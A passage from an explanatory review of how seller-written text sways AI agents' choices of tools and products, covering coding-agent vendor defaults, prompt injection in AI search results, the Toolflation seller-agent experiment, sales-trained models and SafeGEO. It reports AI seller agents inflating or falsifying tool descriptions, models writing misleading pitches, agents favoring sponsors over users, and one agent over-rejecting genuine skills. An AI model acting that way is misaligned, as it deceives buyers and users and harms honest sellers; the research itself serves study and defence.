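Chen and colleagues then tried six tasks, including payroll and trading, in each of three skill ecosystems. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. The sample is small, and they say it was meant to probe the mechanism, not to estimate how common the problem is. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is still surprising, because agreement among three sources had fooled it in only 2.3% of cases about health, finance, law and consumer IT.

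### The vendors that coding agents pick

Coding agents regularly choose software for their users. A developer who asks for a payment page may get code that uses a particular payment company, and replacing it later can be a lot of work. The vendor often hasn't given the agent a tool description to read when it chooses, so the agent relies mostly on what it learned in training and what it finds in the project.

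To measure these defaults, the research firm Amplifying gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools (Ong and Vikati, 2026, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*). The agent's most common answer overall was to write custom code instead of using a vendor, and it gave that answer in 12 of the 20 categories.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with Claude Fable 5 and identified 761 picks. Custom code made up 21.4% of them, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GitHub Actions won all 55 picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe won all 21 for payments. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags that let developers switch features on and off, won none. Fable 5 often named it as an alternative but chose PostHog, which bundles the same function with analytics.

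These defaults vary between models. When asked directly for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 chose PostHog nine times out of nine, while Claude Opus 4.8 divided its picks among PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Statsig. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found that OpenAI's coding agent and Anthropic's had the same top pick in seven of 12 categories, and six of those seven shared picks were custom code. OpenAI's agent recommended Statsig 27% of the time, while Anthropic's never did.

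Many of the tools that agents choose by default are conventional. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) looked at code changes that agents submitted to real projects. The agents mostly used libraries that are standard in each programming language, such as React for web pages in TypeScript, and the new libraries they added were mostly for testing and development.

A more worrying possibility is that a model favors the company that made it. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this on 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. They took the share of code that used services from the model maker's own company or a close partner, and subtracted the same share for three models with no such ties. The subtraction matters because any model might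 choose Amazon's storage service simply because it is popular. The largest differences were:

| Model | Linked company | Single answer | Agent building a whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Six of the ten linked models showed a significant preference in single answers. All seven that the team tested as agents favored their own company, and listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce this bias. In single answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less than the comparison models did, but as an agent it used them 16.3 points more.

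The models also tended to keep using the company they chose first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in a project's first file, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%, even though those files did unrelated jobs. Some of this is reasonable, since a developer may prefer one account and one bill. But four of the five linked models that the team could compare stayed with their own company at rates 30 to 47 points higher than unlinked models stayed with that same company.

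Catal and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of intent, since a company's documentation may be more common in its own model's training data. They also didn't measure whether the choices left developers worse off. The effect on a competing cloud company is much the same whatever the cause, and better documentation may not be enough to overcome it.

Vendors now pay for help becoming the default. Amplifying warns them that a company the agent doesn't pick is "invisible to a growing share of new projects". It sells private benchmarks and the changes to documentation, onboarding and positioning that it considers "most likely to move the model", so it profits when vendors believe that defaults matter and that vendors can change them. Its counts of what agents pick are useful, though some categories are small. There is little public evidence that the changes it sells work.

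One of its suggestions, letting developers try a product before they sign up, is plausible without such evidence. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because the vendor Supabase requires an account and access keys that only a person can create. It arranged the code so that the developer could switch to Supabase later by replacing a single file. A trial without sign-up removes that obstacle, and human developers would probably welcome it too.

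## What happens when all sellers optimize at once

In most experiments so far, one seller changed its text while its competitors kept theirs. But real sellers can copy one another, so if a new title wins sales for one desk pad, the makers of other desk pads will probably rewrite their titles too.

Puerto and colleagues found that this copying shrinks the average gain from rewriting pages. Only one page can come first in an answer, so if every seller rewrites its page and the answer still cites the same pages, a page can move up only if others move down, and the average gain is zero.

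When all sellers optimize at once, users may still benefit if pages become clearer, but manipulation can leave everyone worse off, including the sellers.

### Each seller gains, and all of them lose

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but if everyone acts selfishly, all of them do worse than if everyone had held back. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr found something close to this in commercial AI search (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2025). They published web pages for four invented products, asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one, and varied how many of the pages contained a prompt injection.

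The paper's charts include figures that it doesn't define, but they appear to show how a seller's recommendation rate changes when it starts to manipulate too. In percentage points, they are:

| System | No rival manipulates | One rival does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity with Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
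| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

Nestaas and colleagues conclude that a seller has a reason to manipulate no matter how many rivals already do, and that every product loses recommendations as manipulation spreads. If this reading of the charts is right, the first claim is too strong, because on all four systems the last honest seller would lose recommendations by joining in. With Claude 3 Opus, it would lose almost all of them, because that model often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several injections.

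The first seller to manipulate gains more than the zeros in the table show. These systems can recommend several products at once, so a seller's recommendation rate may stay the same while its rivals disappear from the answer. When Perplexity recommended only one book, that book's page almost always contained an injection.

The team also tested news plugins, an early kind of tool. GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to choose any plugin with a manipulative description, but it chose the plugins less often overall when several had one. Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a neutral plugin that combined many news sources. A single manipulative description could draw it to another plugin, but when several plugins had one, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. Sellers have much less reason to manipulate an agent that reacts this way.

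These were 2024 systems, and Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem. SearchGEO found that hidden commands have since become much less effective. But sellers can face the same dilemma with any method that takes customers from rivals.

### When restraint can last

Sellers who compete repeatedly in the same market might hold back from manipulating AI search results for fear of retaliation. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) works out when that fear is enough to deter them.

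In the model, two sellers of interchangeable products share a market worth 1 in each round. Manipulating costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A seller who succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, the AI's answers get worse and the market shrinks to a fraction *β*, which they share. A seller's expected payoffs are:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad T = \tfrac{1+p}{2} - c, \qquad S = \tfrac{1-p}{2}, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$$

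Here *R* is the payoff when both hold back, *T* when only this seller manipulates, *S* when only the rival does, and *Q* when both do. Suppose manipulation works 60% of the time and costs 0.05, and a double success halves the market:

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds back** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Seller manipulates** | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Manipulating pays better in both columns, so in a single round both sellers do it. Each then gets 0.36 instead of 0.50.

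Now suppose that they play indefinitely, and that each holds back until the other manipulates, then manipulates forever. Cheating brings an extra 0.25 at once and costs 0.14 in every later round. Whether that is worth it depends on *δ*, the value today of a dollar in the next round. Restraint lasts if

$$\delta \ge \delta^{*} = \frac{T-R}{T-Q} = \frac{0.25}{0.39} \approx 0.64$$

A business that expects to be around next month should easily pass that test. But if the rival retaliates only once and then forgives, the threat deters less, and the threshold rises to 1 − 2*c*/*p*, or 0.83.

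Restraint is probably much more fragile in practice. Hu shows that it depends on the seller most tempted to manipulate, such as one that can do so more cheaply or cares less about the future. The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other manipulated. A real seller sees only that its product has dropped in the recommendations, which an update to the AI model can also cause, as it did for the Fitbit watch that lost 25 percentage points of market share.

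A partial defence can make restraint slightly harder. In the example, *δ*\* would be 0.60 if manipulation always worked. Cutting its success rate to 60% raises the threshold to 0.64, because a war between the sellers does less damage and they have less reason to fear it. Users may still be better off, since more of the attempts fail. A much stronger defence works in this example, because manipulation only breaks even at a 10% success rate and loses money below that. But if weak manipulation costs almost nothing, some sellers may still find it worthwhile.

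### Ten tools, twenty rounds

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on what happens when every seller in a market optimizes. It observes real AI agents writing the listings, whereas Hu models sellers with equations.

It used real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, and went as follows:

1. For each platform, the team took ten popular tools from the Apify store, one per vendor. It chose them by usage, without considering what their descriptions claimed.
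2. It picked 30 products or accounts, from famous to obscure, and 12 fields, such as price, rating or follower count. Each combination became a question, which made 360 questions per platform.
3. It ran every tool on every product or account and recorded which fields came back. After that, the researchers knew which tools could answer each question.
4. In round zero, a buyer agent received each question with the vendors' own descriptions and called one tool. The tools had random code names, and their order changed for every question.
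5. Before each of the next 19 rounds, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite its description, in at most 300 characters. The buyer agent then answered all 360 questions again.

On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four tools could answer none. A buyer who chose at random would succeed 28% of the time, compared with 98% for one who chose the right tool for each question. On Instagram, these two success rates were 35% and 94%.

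Each seller agent received its tool's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real output record. It also received every competitor's current description and data on how often buyers had picked each tool, but not the buyers' questions. The only goal in its instructions was to be selected more often in the next round, with no mention of rivals or honesty.

Five models acted as sellers, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, acted as buyers. Pairing each seller model with each buyer on each of two platforms made 20 markets. Each market had ten sellers, all using the same model.

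### Three ways to count a claim

Tang and colleagues counted the fields that each description claimed and compared them with two kinds of evidence:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|K_t|, \qquad u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|K_t \setminus E_t|, \qquad o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|K_t \setminus D_t|$$

Here *n* is the number of tools and *K<sub>t</sub>* is the set of fields that tool *t*'s description claims. *E<sub>t</sub>* is the set of fields in the sample record its seller saw, and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the set of fields the tool returns for at least half of the 30 products or accounts. The symbol ∖ means "but not in". So *κ* is the average number of claimed fields, *u* is the average number of unsupported claims and *o* is the average number of overclaimed fields.

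Unsupported claims measure a seller's honesty, while overclaimed fields measure the accuracy of its description. Suppose a seller says its tool returns price, rating and stock. Its sample record shows only price and stock, but the tool usually returns price and rating and rarely returns stock. The rating claim is unsupported because the sample has no rating, even though the tool usually returns one. Stock is overclaimed because the tool rarely returns it, though the sample gave the seller some reason to claim it.

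The team calls growth in claimed fields "toolflation" and measures its severity by the number of unsupported claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the claims in each description. Because Gemini was also one of the sellers, the team used Claude Opus 5 to check a sample, and the two models' decisions matched at least 97% of the time.

### Sixteen markets held and four collapsed

Claims grew in all 20 markets. The growth was mild with four of the seller models, whose final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 unsupported claims. On Amazon, overclaimed fields still rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6.

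With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final descriptions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. About half of what they claimed was missing from the records their sellers had seen. These are the results over the last five rounds:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyer success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
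| The vendors (round zero) | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

The ranges cover the two buyer agents, and the shares are averages of the two.

Seller competition often helped buyers in the 16 mild markets. Buyers' success ended above its starting level in 11 of them and never ended more than seven points below it. A description that names the fields a tool returns helps an agent choose between capable tools, even if one or two of the named fields are wrong. Accurate rewriting helped buyers in a similar way in the MCP study by Wang, Li and colleagues.

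The four Gemini markets went very differently. Average success fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Sellers copied the most popular descriptions, and in one round the descriptions of six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and picked the first one listed 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The order was random, so this was nearly the same as choosing at random.

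One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any of the questions. At first its seller agent described it accurately, and no buyer picked it. By round four, the agent was presenting it as a product scraper (a tool that collects data from product pages), and Claude Code picked it ten times. In later rounds it got as many as 53 picks. Twice the agent went back to describing it as a database of sellers, and both times the picks stopped until the agent copied the product scrapers again. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't have learned from the previous change. With the other four seller models and the same buyer, the database ended the run with an accurate description and no picks.

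### What happened to the best tool

The most capable tool lost at least ten points of share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. Even sellers that stayed fairly honest often took customers from the best product.

In the mild markets, those customers went to other capable tools. With DeepSeek's sellers on Amazon, the best tool's share fell by two thirds, from 63% to 21%, yet buyers succeeded about as often as before. In the Gemini markets, many of the choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing. No buyer had chosen these tools in round zero, but they ended with between a quarter and two fifths of all choices.

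Results differed widely between buyers, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. How often the best product is chosen could therefore depend on which company's agent customers use.

### Why free claims stop meaning anything

The four markets that collapsed fit an older economic theory. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can check, is informative only as far as the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In these markets, a buyer wants a tool that works, while every seller wants to be picked whether or not its tool works.

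A small example shows what follows. Suppose five good tools answer 90% of questions and five bad ones answer 10%. At first only the good tools claim to return stock levels, so buyers choose among those five and succeed 90% of the time. Then *k* of the bad tools add the same claim:

$$\text{success}(k) = \frac{5 \times 0.9 + k \times 0.1}{5 + k}$$

When one bad seller falsely makes the claim, buyers' success rate drops to 77%. It falls to 60% when three do and 50% when all five do, which is the rate buyers would get by ignoring the descriptions. Each bad seller has a reason to add the claim because it gains a share of the market at no cost, where before it got no picks. Good sellers can't solve the problem by dropping the claim, because buyers would then skip them.

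George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" describes how buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Tool quality can fall for a similar reason. In the example, suppose buyers make 1,000 calls a month at $1 each, and keeping a tool good costs its vendor $60 a month. While the claim is informative, each good tool earns $200 and a bad one earns nothing. Once every tool makes the claim, each earns $100, and a vendor who lets a good tool decay saves $60 and loses no customers. If all five vendors of good tools do that, the success rate falls from 50% to 10%.

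The collapsed markets closely fit the cheap-talk part of this story. On Amazon, buyers did barely better than chance, and the best tool's 11% share was close to the 10% it would get from an even split among ten tools. But the study can't show whether good vendors would give up, because the tools never changed.

### Why most markets didn't collapse

The theory predicts inflation in all 20 markets, because sellers had the same incentive in each. Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, conclude that buyers in the other 16 were protected only because the seller models did not act on that incentive.

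The Gemini sellers rewrote their descriptions less often than any other model's, but still did so in 77% of their turns, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The buyers were also the same, and the contact database shows that inflated claims did bring in customers.

The team also changed the sellers' instructions in ten-round reruns on Amazon, with Claude Code as the buyer. When it told Gemini 3.8 Flash to describe only what the tool returns, buyers succeeded 94% of the time in the later rounds, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When it told Gemini that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being picked, success fell to 30%. So Gemini could describe its tools accurately but didn't by default. Neither change made much difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose buyers succeeded 92% to 93% of the time in every version. The researchers didn't put the other three models under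 the same pressure.

Some of what the other models did may have been salesmanship rather than restraint. Claude Opus 5 advertised the contact database as the tool for finding the companies behind Amazon listings, and stressed that it was not for products. This pitch was honest, but it was also an ordinary sales strategy. The sellers didn't know what buyers were asking, so standing out may have looked like a good way to win customers.

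This protection depends on vendors, who choose both the model and its instructions. A vendor with a weak tool earned nothing from an honest seller agent and a fair amount from a dishonest one. Nobody has tested a market in which one seller who inflates claims competes with nine who show restraint. Hu's result about the most tempted seller suggests that such a market could go badly, especially if the others copy the winner.

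### Training a model to sell

Vendors could also train a model on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. (Moloch is a name some writers use for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the two pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

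The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 other products:

| Model | Trained on | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

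The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of the results table. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. With Qwen, misrepresentation rose by more but sales hardly changed. Results also depended on how El and Zou described the customers. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with comments included.

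The effect is small but plausible, because the training rewards whatever the simulated customers like, and they couldn't check any claims. The models made unsupported claims despite instructions to stay truthful. One described a watch case as silicone, a material the product information didn't mention. The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

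The Gemini sellers in Toolflation inflated their claims far more without any such training. The other four models were more restrained, but they could begin to inflate their claims more if vendors train them on which listings win. El and Zou point out that simulated customers are realistic for this kind of training when the real customers are also AI agents.

### Prices, reputation and second chances

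Toolflation leaves out several things that might have protected its buyers, including price competition. The researchers told buyers that all tools cost the same and didn't let sellers mention price. This isolates the effect of the descriptions, but in a real store the vendor of a weak tool might have to charge less. But competition between AI pricing agents may not lower prices as much as buyers would hope. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies a textbook market where identical sellers should undercut one another until prices are close to costs. AI pricing agents could often keep prices higher, depending on how companies deployed them and which competitors they faced.

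Buying agents also couldn't try a second tool, because each session ended as soon as they called one. The next question went to a new session with no memory of the last. A real agent that gets an empty result could try another tool, which would take an extra call but recover some of the lost answers. If the agent remembered the failure, the seller of the bad tool would lose the next sale too.

Vendor names and usage counts were also hidden, so sellers had no reputation to protect. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where sellers did have a reputation to protect. AI merchants wrote product listings, and the platform couldn't check their claims. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a merchant's rating when complaints rose above the level an honest seller would get by accident. A lower rating meant fewer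 sales.

The merchants often made things up when lying had no penalty, and did so much less once it reduced their sales. But the rating system alone was not enough. The merchants held back after Yang and colleagues added a short note, shown only when a merchant's rating had fallen, asking it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the rule in the merchant's instructions did not prompt the same self-correction. Merchants asked to be honest still fabricated at rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. In Toolflation, one sentence about honesty was enough for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it may not be enough for other models or in other markets.

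The questions in Toolflation may also have made lying look more profitable than it usually is. No buyer asked for a seller's contact details, so an honest description of the contact database would have won no customers, and there were none to lose by describing it as a product scraper. In a real store, some people want those details, and a vendor that hid its tool's purpose would lose those customers.

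## When a swayed choice harms the user

Most experiments on sellers' text measure how often it changes an agent's choice. A changed choice harms the user only if the new option is worse than the old one. Many of the experiments can't show harm, because the options were identical or nobody had worked out which was best.

### Decision loss

The cost to the user is the decision loss, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option the agent chose:

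$$L = \max_{j \in A} v_j - v_c$$

Here *A* is the set of available options, *v<sub>j</sub>* is what option *j* is worth to the user minus its price, and *c* is the option the agent chose. Suppose the best lamp is worth $60 to a user and costs $30, so its value is $30. If the agent instead buys a $35 lamp worth $45 to the user, that lamp's value is $10 and the decision loss is $20.

Agents also make bad choices without any help from sellers, so the harm a text does is the loss it adds. When there are two options, each pick that moves to the promoted one costs the user the difference in value between them. The average added loss is therefore

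$$\Delta L = \Delta S \times (v_{\text{rival}} - v_{\text{promoted}})$$

where Δ*S* is the rise in the promoted option's selection share. If the promoted option is the better one, Δ*L* is negative and the text has helped the user.

Wang's experiments show that the shift in an agent's picks and the user's loss can differ widely. Praise moved about 43 percentage points of share between tools with the same functional description, but the value gap was zero, so the shift added no loss. When the praised tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, the smaller model's picks of that tool rose by 35 points. If a finished task is worth $1 to the user and a failed one is worth nothing, the praise cost the user an average of 35 cents per request. A tool for the wrong country was just as useless, but praise never moved any picks to it, so it added no loss.

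A promoted tool can also gain a large share of agents' choices while users lose little. In one of Wang's exploratory tests, the tasks called for broad coverage, and the promoted search tool returned five results while its rival returned ten. GPT-5.4-mini picked the five-result tool in every trial and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 98%, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are among the highest error rates in the study, but five results may be enough for many users.

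Tang and colleagues measured a simple form of decision loss in their tool markets by counting "lost" questions, which some tool could have answered but the chosen one could not. In the Amazon markets that collapsed, the share of lost questions rose from roughly 9% to 68%.

Research with people has so far found a large shift in choices but no measured loss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an eBook through either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search. But when the researchers compared keeping the book with taking $1, the persuaded group did not value its books significantly less, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence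 Channel* (2026). This may be because the sponsored books were picked at random and so were no worse than the rest on average. In a real market, the sellers with the weakest products may have the most reason to pay for promotion.

### What SafeGEO's 83.2 measures

Wen and colleagues built SafeGEO, published in June 2026, to test whether sellers' text gets flawed products recommended. They wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and AI tools that transcribe meetings. ChatGPT's shopping research feature supplied the candidate products and the pages about them. GPT-5.5 then divided each request into firm requirements and softer preferences, and the team scored every product:

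$$U = \alpha\kappa + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_j g_j - \lambda R$$

Here *κ* is the share of the hard requirements that the product meets, *g<sub>j</sub>* is how well it satisfies preference *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that preference. *R* is a penalty for problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns, and *α* and *λ* set the balance between the parts. A product that meets every requirement ranks above one that doesn't, whatever their scores. The tested models never saw the scores, and human reviewers audited 60 of the cases.

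For each request, the team chose three products that were not the best. They promoted one product at a time by rewriting a single page that its seller controls. Every other source stayed truthful. The 22 kinds of rewrite consist of seven basic techniques, seven combinations of them and eight realistic formats, such as a buyer's guide or an FAQ. In one technique, the seller leaves out a limitation. For example, a transcription service's page might not mention that single sign-on, which the user needs, comes only with the expensive plan.

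The table compares a truthful rewrite of the page with the average of the eight realistic formats:

| Model | Flawed product in the top three | First pick breaks a firm requirement | A best product in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% → 79.6% | 16.9% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% → 78.3% | 24.2% → 83.7% | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% → 90.9% | 41.1% → 90.7% | 50.7% → 47.9% |

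The headline figure, an increase of "up to 83.2 percentage points", comes from one format on one model. A page that combined all seven techniques raised how often Devstral ranked the flawed product in the top three from 12.7% to 95.9%. An earlier version of Wen and colleagues' abstract wrongly gave this increase as "83.2%" and called it an average. It is the largest result among the realistic formats, and as a relative increase it would be about 655%. The averages in the table are still increases of 70 to 78 points, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only slightly less affected, with an increase of 68 points.

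The last column matters most for how much users lose. The flawed product usually appeared in the top three alongside the best one, so a user who compares the three and checks them against the requirements can often still find a good one. But a user whose agent buys the first pick would usually get something that breaks a firm requirement. Some of these failures come from the model rather than the seller's page, since Devstral's first pick broke a requirement 41.1% of the time even when the page was truthful.

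Gemma placed the promoted product in the top three in 92.8% of the answers where it overlooked the product's flaw, and still did so in 58.6% of the answers where it recognized the flaw.

SafeGEO probably overstates the risk in real shopping because its tests always gave the model the rewritten page, whereas Yin and colleagues found that search often fails to retrieve altered listings. Its definition of harmful promotion is also broad, since it counts any rise in the ranking by a product that is not the best one, even if it is nearly as good. The figures on broken requirements avoid this problem and are still concerning.

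### The argument that agents serve users worse

The worry about sellers' text comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Agents choose by reading text that sellers control.
2. Sellers know this and invest in the text.
3. The text works whether or not the product suits the user.
4. Users rarely see or check the options that the agent rejected.

If all four are true, agents serve users worse because of what sellers write.

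Sellers control only part of what an agent reads. They don't award the badges that swayed agents in the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, and a false price is exposed at checkout. But a small part may be enough to sway the agent. In SafeGEO, one page was enough to promote a flawed product while all the other sources were accurate. An agent choosing a software tool may have only the provider's description.

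Probably the best objection to the argument is that spending on text can help users. Many tool descriptions are inaccurate or incomplete, and in most of the Toolflation markets buyers did at least as well after sellers rewrote them. But sellers earn money from selection share, not from a low decision loss. If calling a lamp "world-class" gets it chosen as often as stating its brightness does, the maker has no commercial reason to state the brightness instead.

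*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for paid ads in the data that MCP servers return to agents, and found evidence of them on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. This is a lower bound, because nearly 160,000 other servers required credentials, but it suggests that paid placement in tool results is not yet a big business.

There is good evidence that text can overcome a poor fit often enough to matter, which is all the argument requires. But it doesn't always work. Praise didn't get Wang's agents to choose a tool for the wrong country, and some models resist cruder tricks, as Claude Opus did in the shopping test that Manic describes.

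Text can promote a flawed product without lying. One of SafeGEO's formats stresses a product's popularity without falsely claiming that it meets the user's requirements. It got flawed products into the top three 73% to 89% of the time, about as often as a checklist with false claims did. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) describes a similar result from CAVEAT, a test by Li and colleagues in marketplaces where the best product for the user is known. Agents bought that product far less often when they faced sponsored placement, fees revealed late and preselected bundles, although all the information was true.

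Better models may not solve this problem by reasoning more. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models from three companies on interfaces designed to steer their choices. Extra reasoning did not remove the bias, but it changed which kind of nudge worked best, so a seller might have to change tactics but could still influence the choice.

Users can check a chatbot's recommendation by opening the citations, and chatbots often show several products to compare, but few users seem to do either. Most participants in the eBook experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and labels on sponsored books did not significantly help. Ads that arrive through a tool may have no label at all. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads that Pouryousef and colleagues examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links concealed where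 they led.

The conclusion is harder to judge than the premises, because it depends on what "worse" means. Advertising sways people too, and agents may be better at ignoring some of it. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to online ads aimed at humans. Wadi and Ma found that an option's place in the list affected agents less than people. In *The Illusion of Choice*, manipulated sources and instructions lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and that of agents by up to 28. However, those people were relying on a manipulated AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done by themselves.

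There is only limited evidence that AI advice leaves shoppers worse off than no AI at all. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on a chatbot's shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products, though sellers' text was not necessarily the reason.

Manipulative text can make an agent serve its user worse than the same agent would without it, but that doesn't show that the user should go back to shopping alone. Even if agents are better shoppers on average, their mistakes are a concern because they are correlated. Text that sways one model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas people shopping for themselves may fall for different ads.

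### Whom the agent works for

An agent can also cause the user a loss without misreading anything, if its operator has told it to serve someone else. For example, a store's assistant might run on the same model and read the same listings as the user's own assistant, but favor the store.

In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party that a shopping agent represents, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, which counts their results among the existing evidence of sponsorship bias. The agents that penalized products tagged "Sponsored" were shopping for a user, so that earlier finding may not apply to an agent that represents the store.

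In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models only a mild hint about sponsorship in the system prompt. According to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), who repeated the test on 12 models, most of the leading models then recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. They also report that a short prompt from the user can prevent this.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, disputes what this means. It points out that the test treats the cheapest flight as the best, though some travelers would pay more for a better airline. For them, the fare difference overstates the decision loss. The post also argues that the models were following instructions, so the test isn't evidence that any deployed assistant steers its users. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but a traveler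 who wanted the cheap flight loses the same amount whether a seller misled the agent or the operator instructed it.

An agent that is loyal to the user could also correct some of a platform's bias. Amazon uses an algorithm called the Buy Box to choose the default seller when several offer the same product. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among those sellers instead, and found that targeted instructions could bring their choices closer to what the user needed. Users would need to know whether their agent works for them, and Sally Hubbard argues in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers should at least guarantee that users know this.

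### Losses beyond the bad purchase

Decision loss doesn't count harm to honest sellers. When praise in a description shifts 43 percentage points of market share between identical tools, the user loses nothing, but the provider with the plain description loses nearly half the market. The best tool also often lost customers in Tang and colleagues' mild markets, where a study of users alone would have found little harm.

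Hidden advertising also harms communities. The moderators of r/biohackers had to police posts for it, and members could no longer start new threads about peptides. Agents may then give less weight to what honest members write. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents already give much less weight to items from Reddit and Facebook, which could lead them to pass over the item that fits the request.

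An agent that is too suspicious can also harm users, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it rejected OpenClaw or its genuine skills. If an agent rejects the best product, the user gets the next best one or nothing, and the difference is a decision loss. Luo and Chen warn that filtering out unfamiliar brands could suppress legitimate products. New companies would probably suffer most, because an unknown real brand looks a lot like a fake one.

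How suspicious an agent should be depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of flawed recommendations and 10% of good ones. Each flawed purchase costs the user $30, and each good product blocked costs $5. If five recommendations in 100 are flawed, the filter saves $120 and costs $47.50. If only one is flawed, it saves $24 and costs $49.50, so users would be better off without it.

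## What protects agents from being swayed

A defence's value depends on how much manipulation it stops and how much users lose because of it. Researchers have tried applying defences to the agent, the sources it reads, the marketplace that lists the options, and the AI that writes the sales text.

### Telling the agent to be careful

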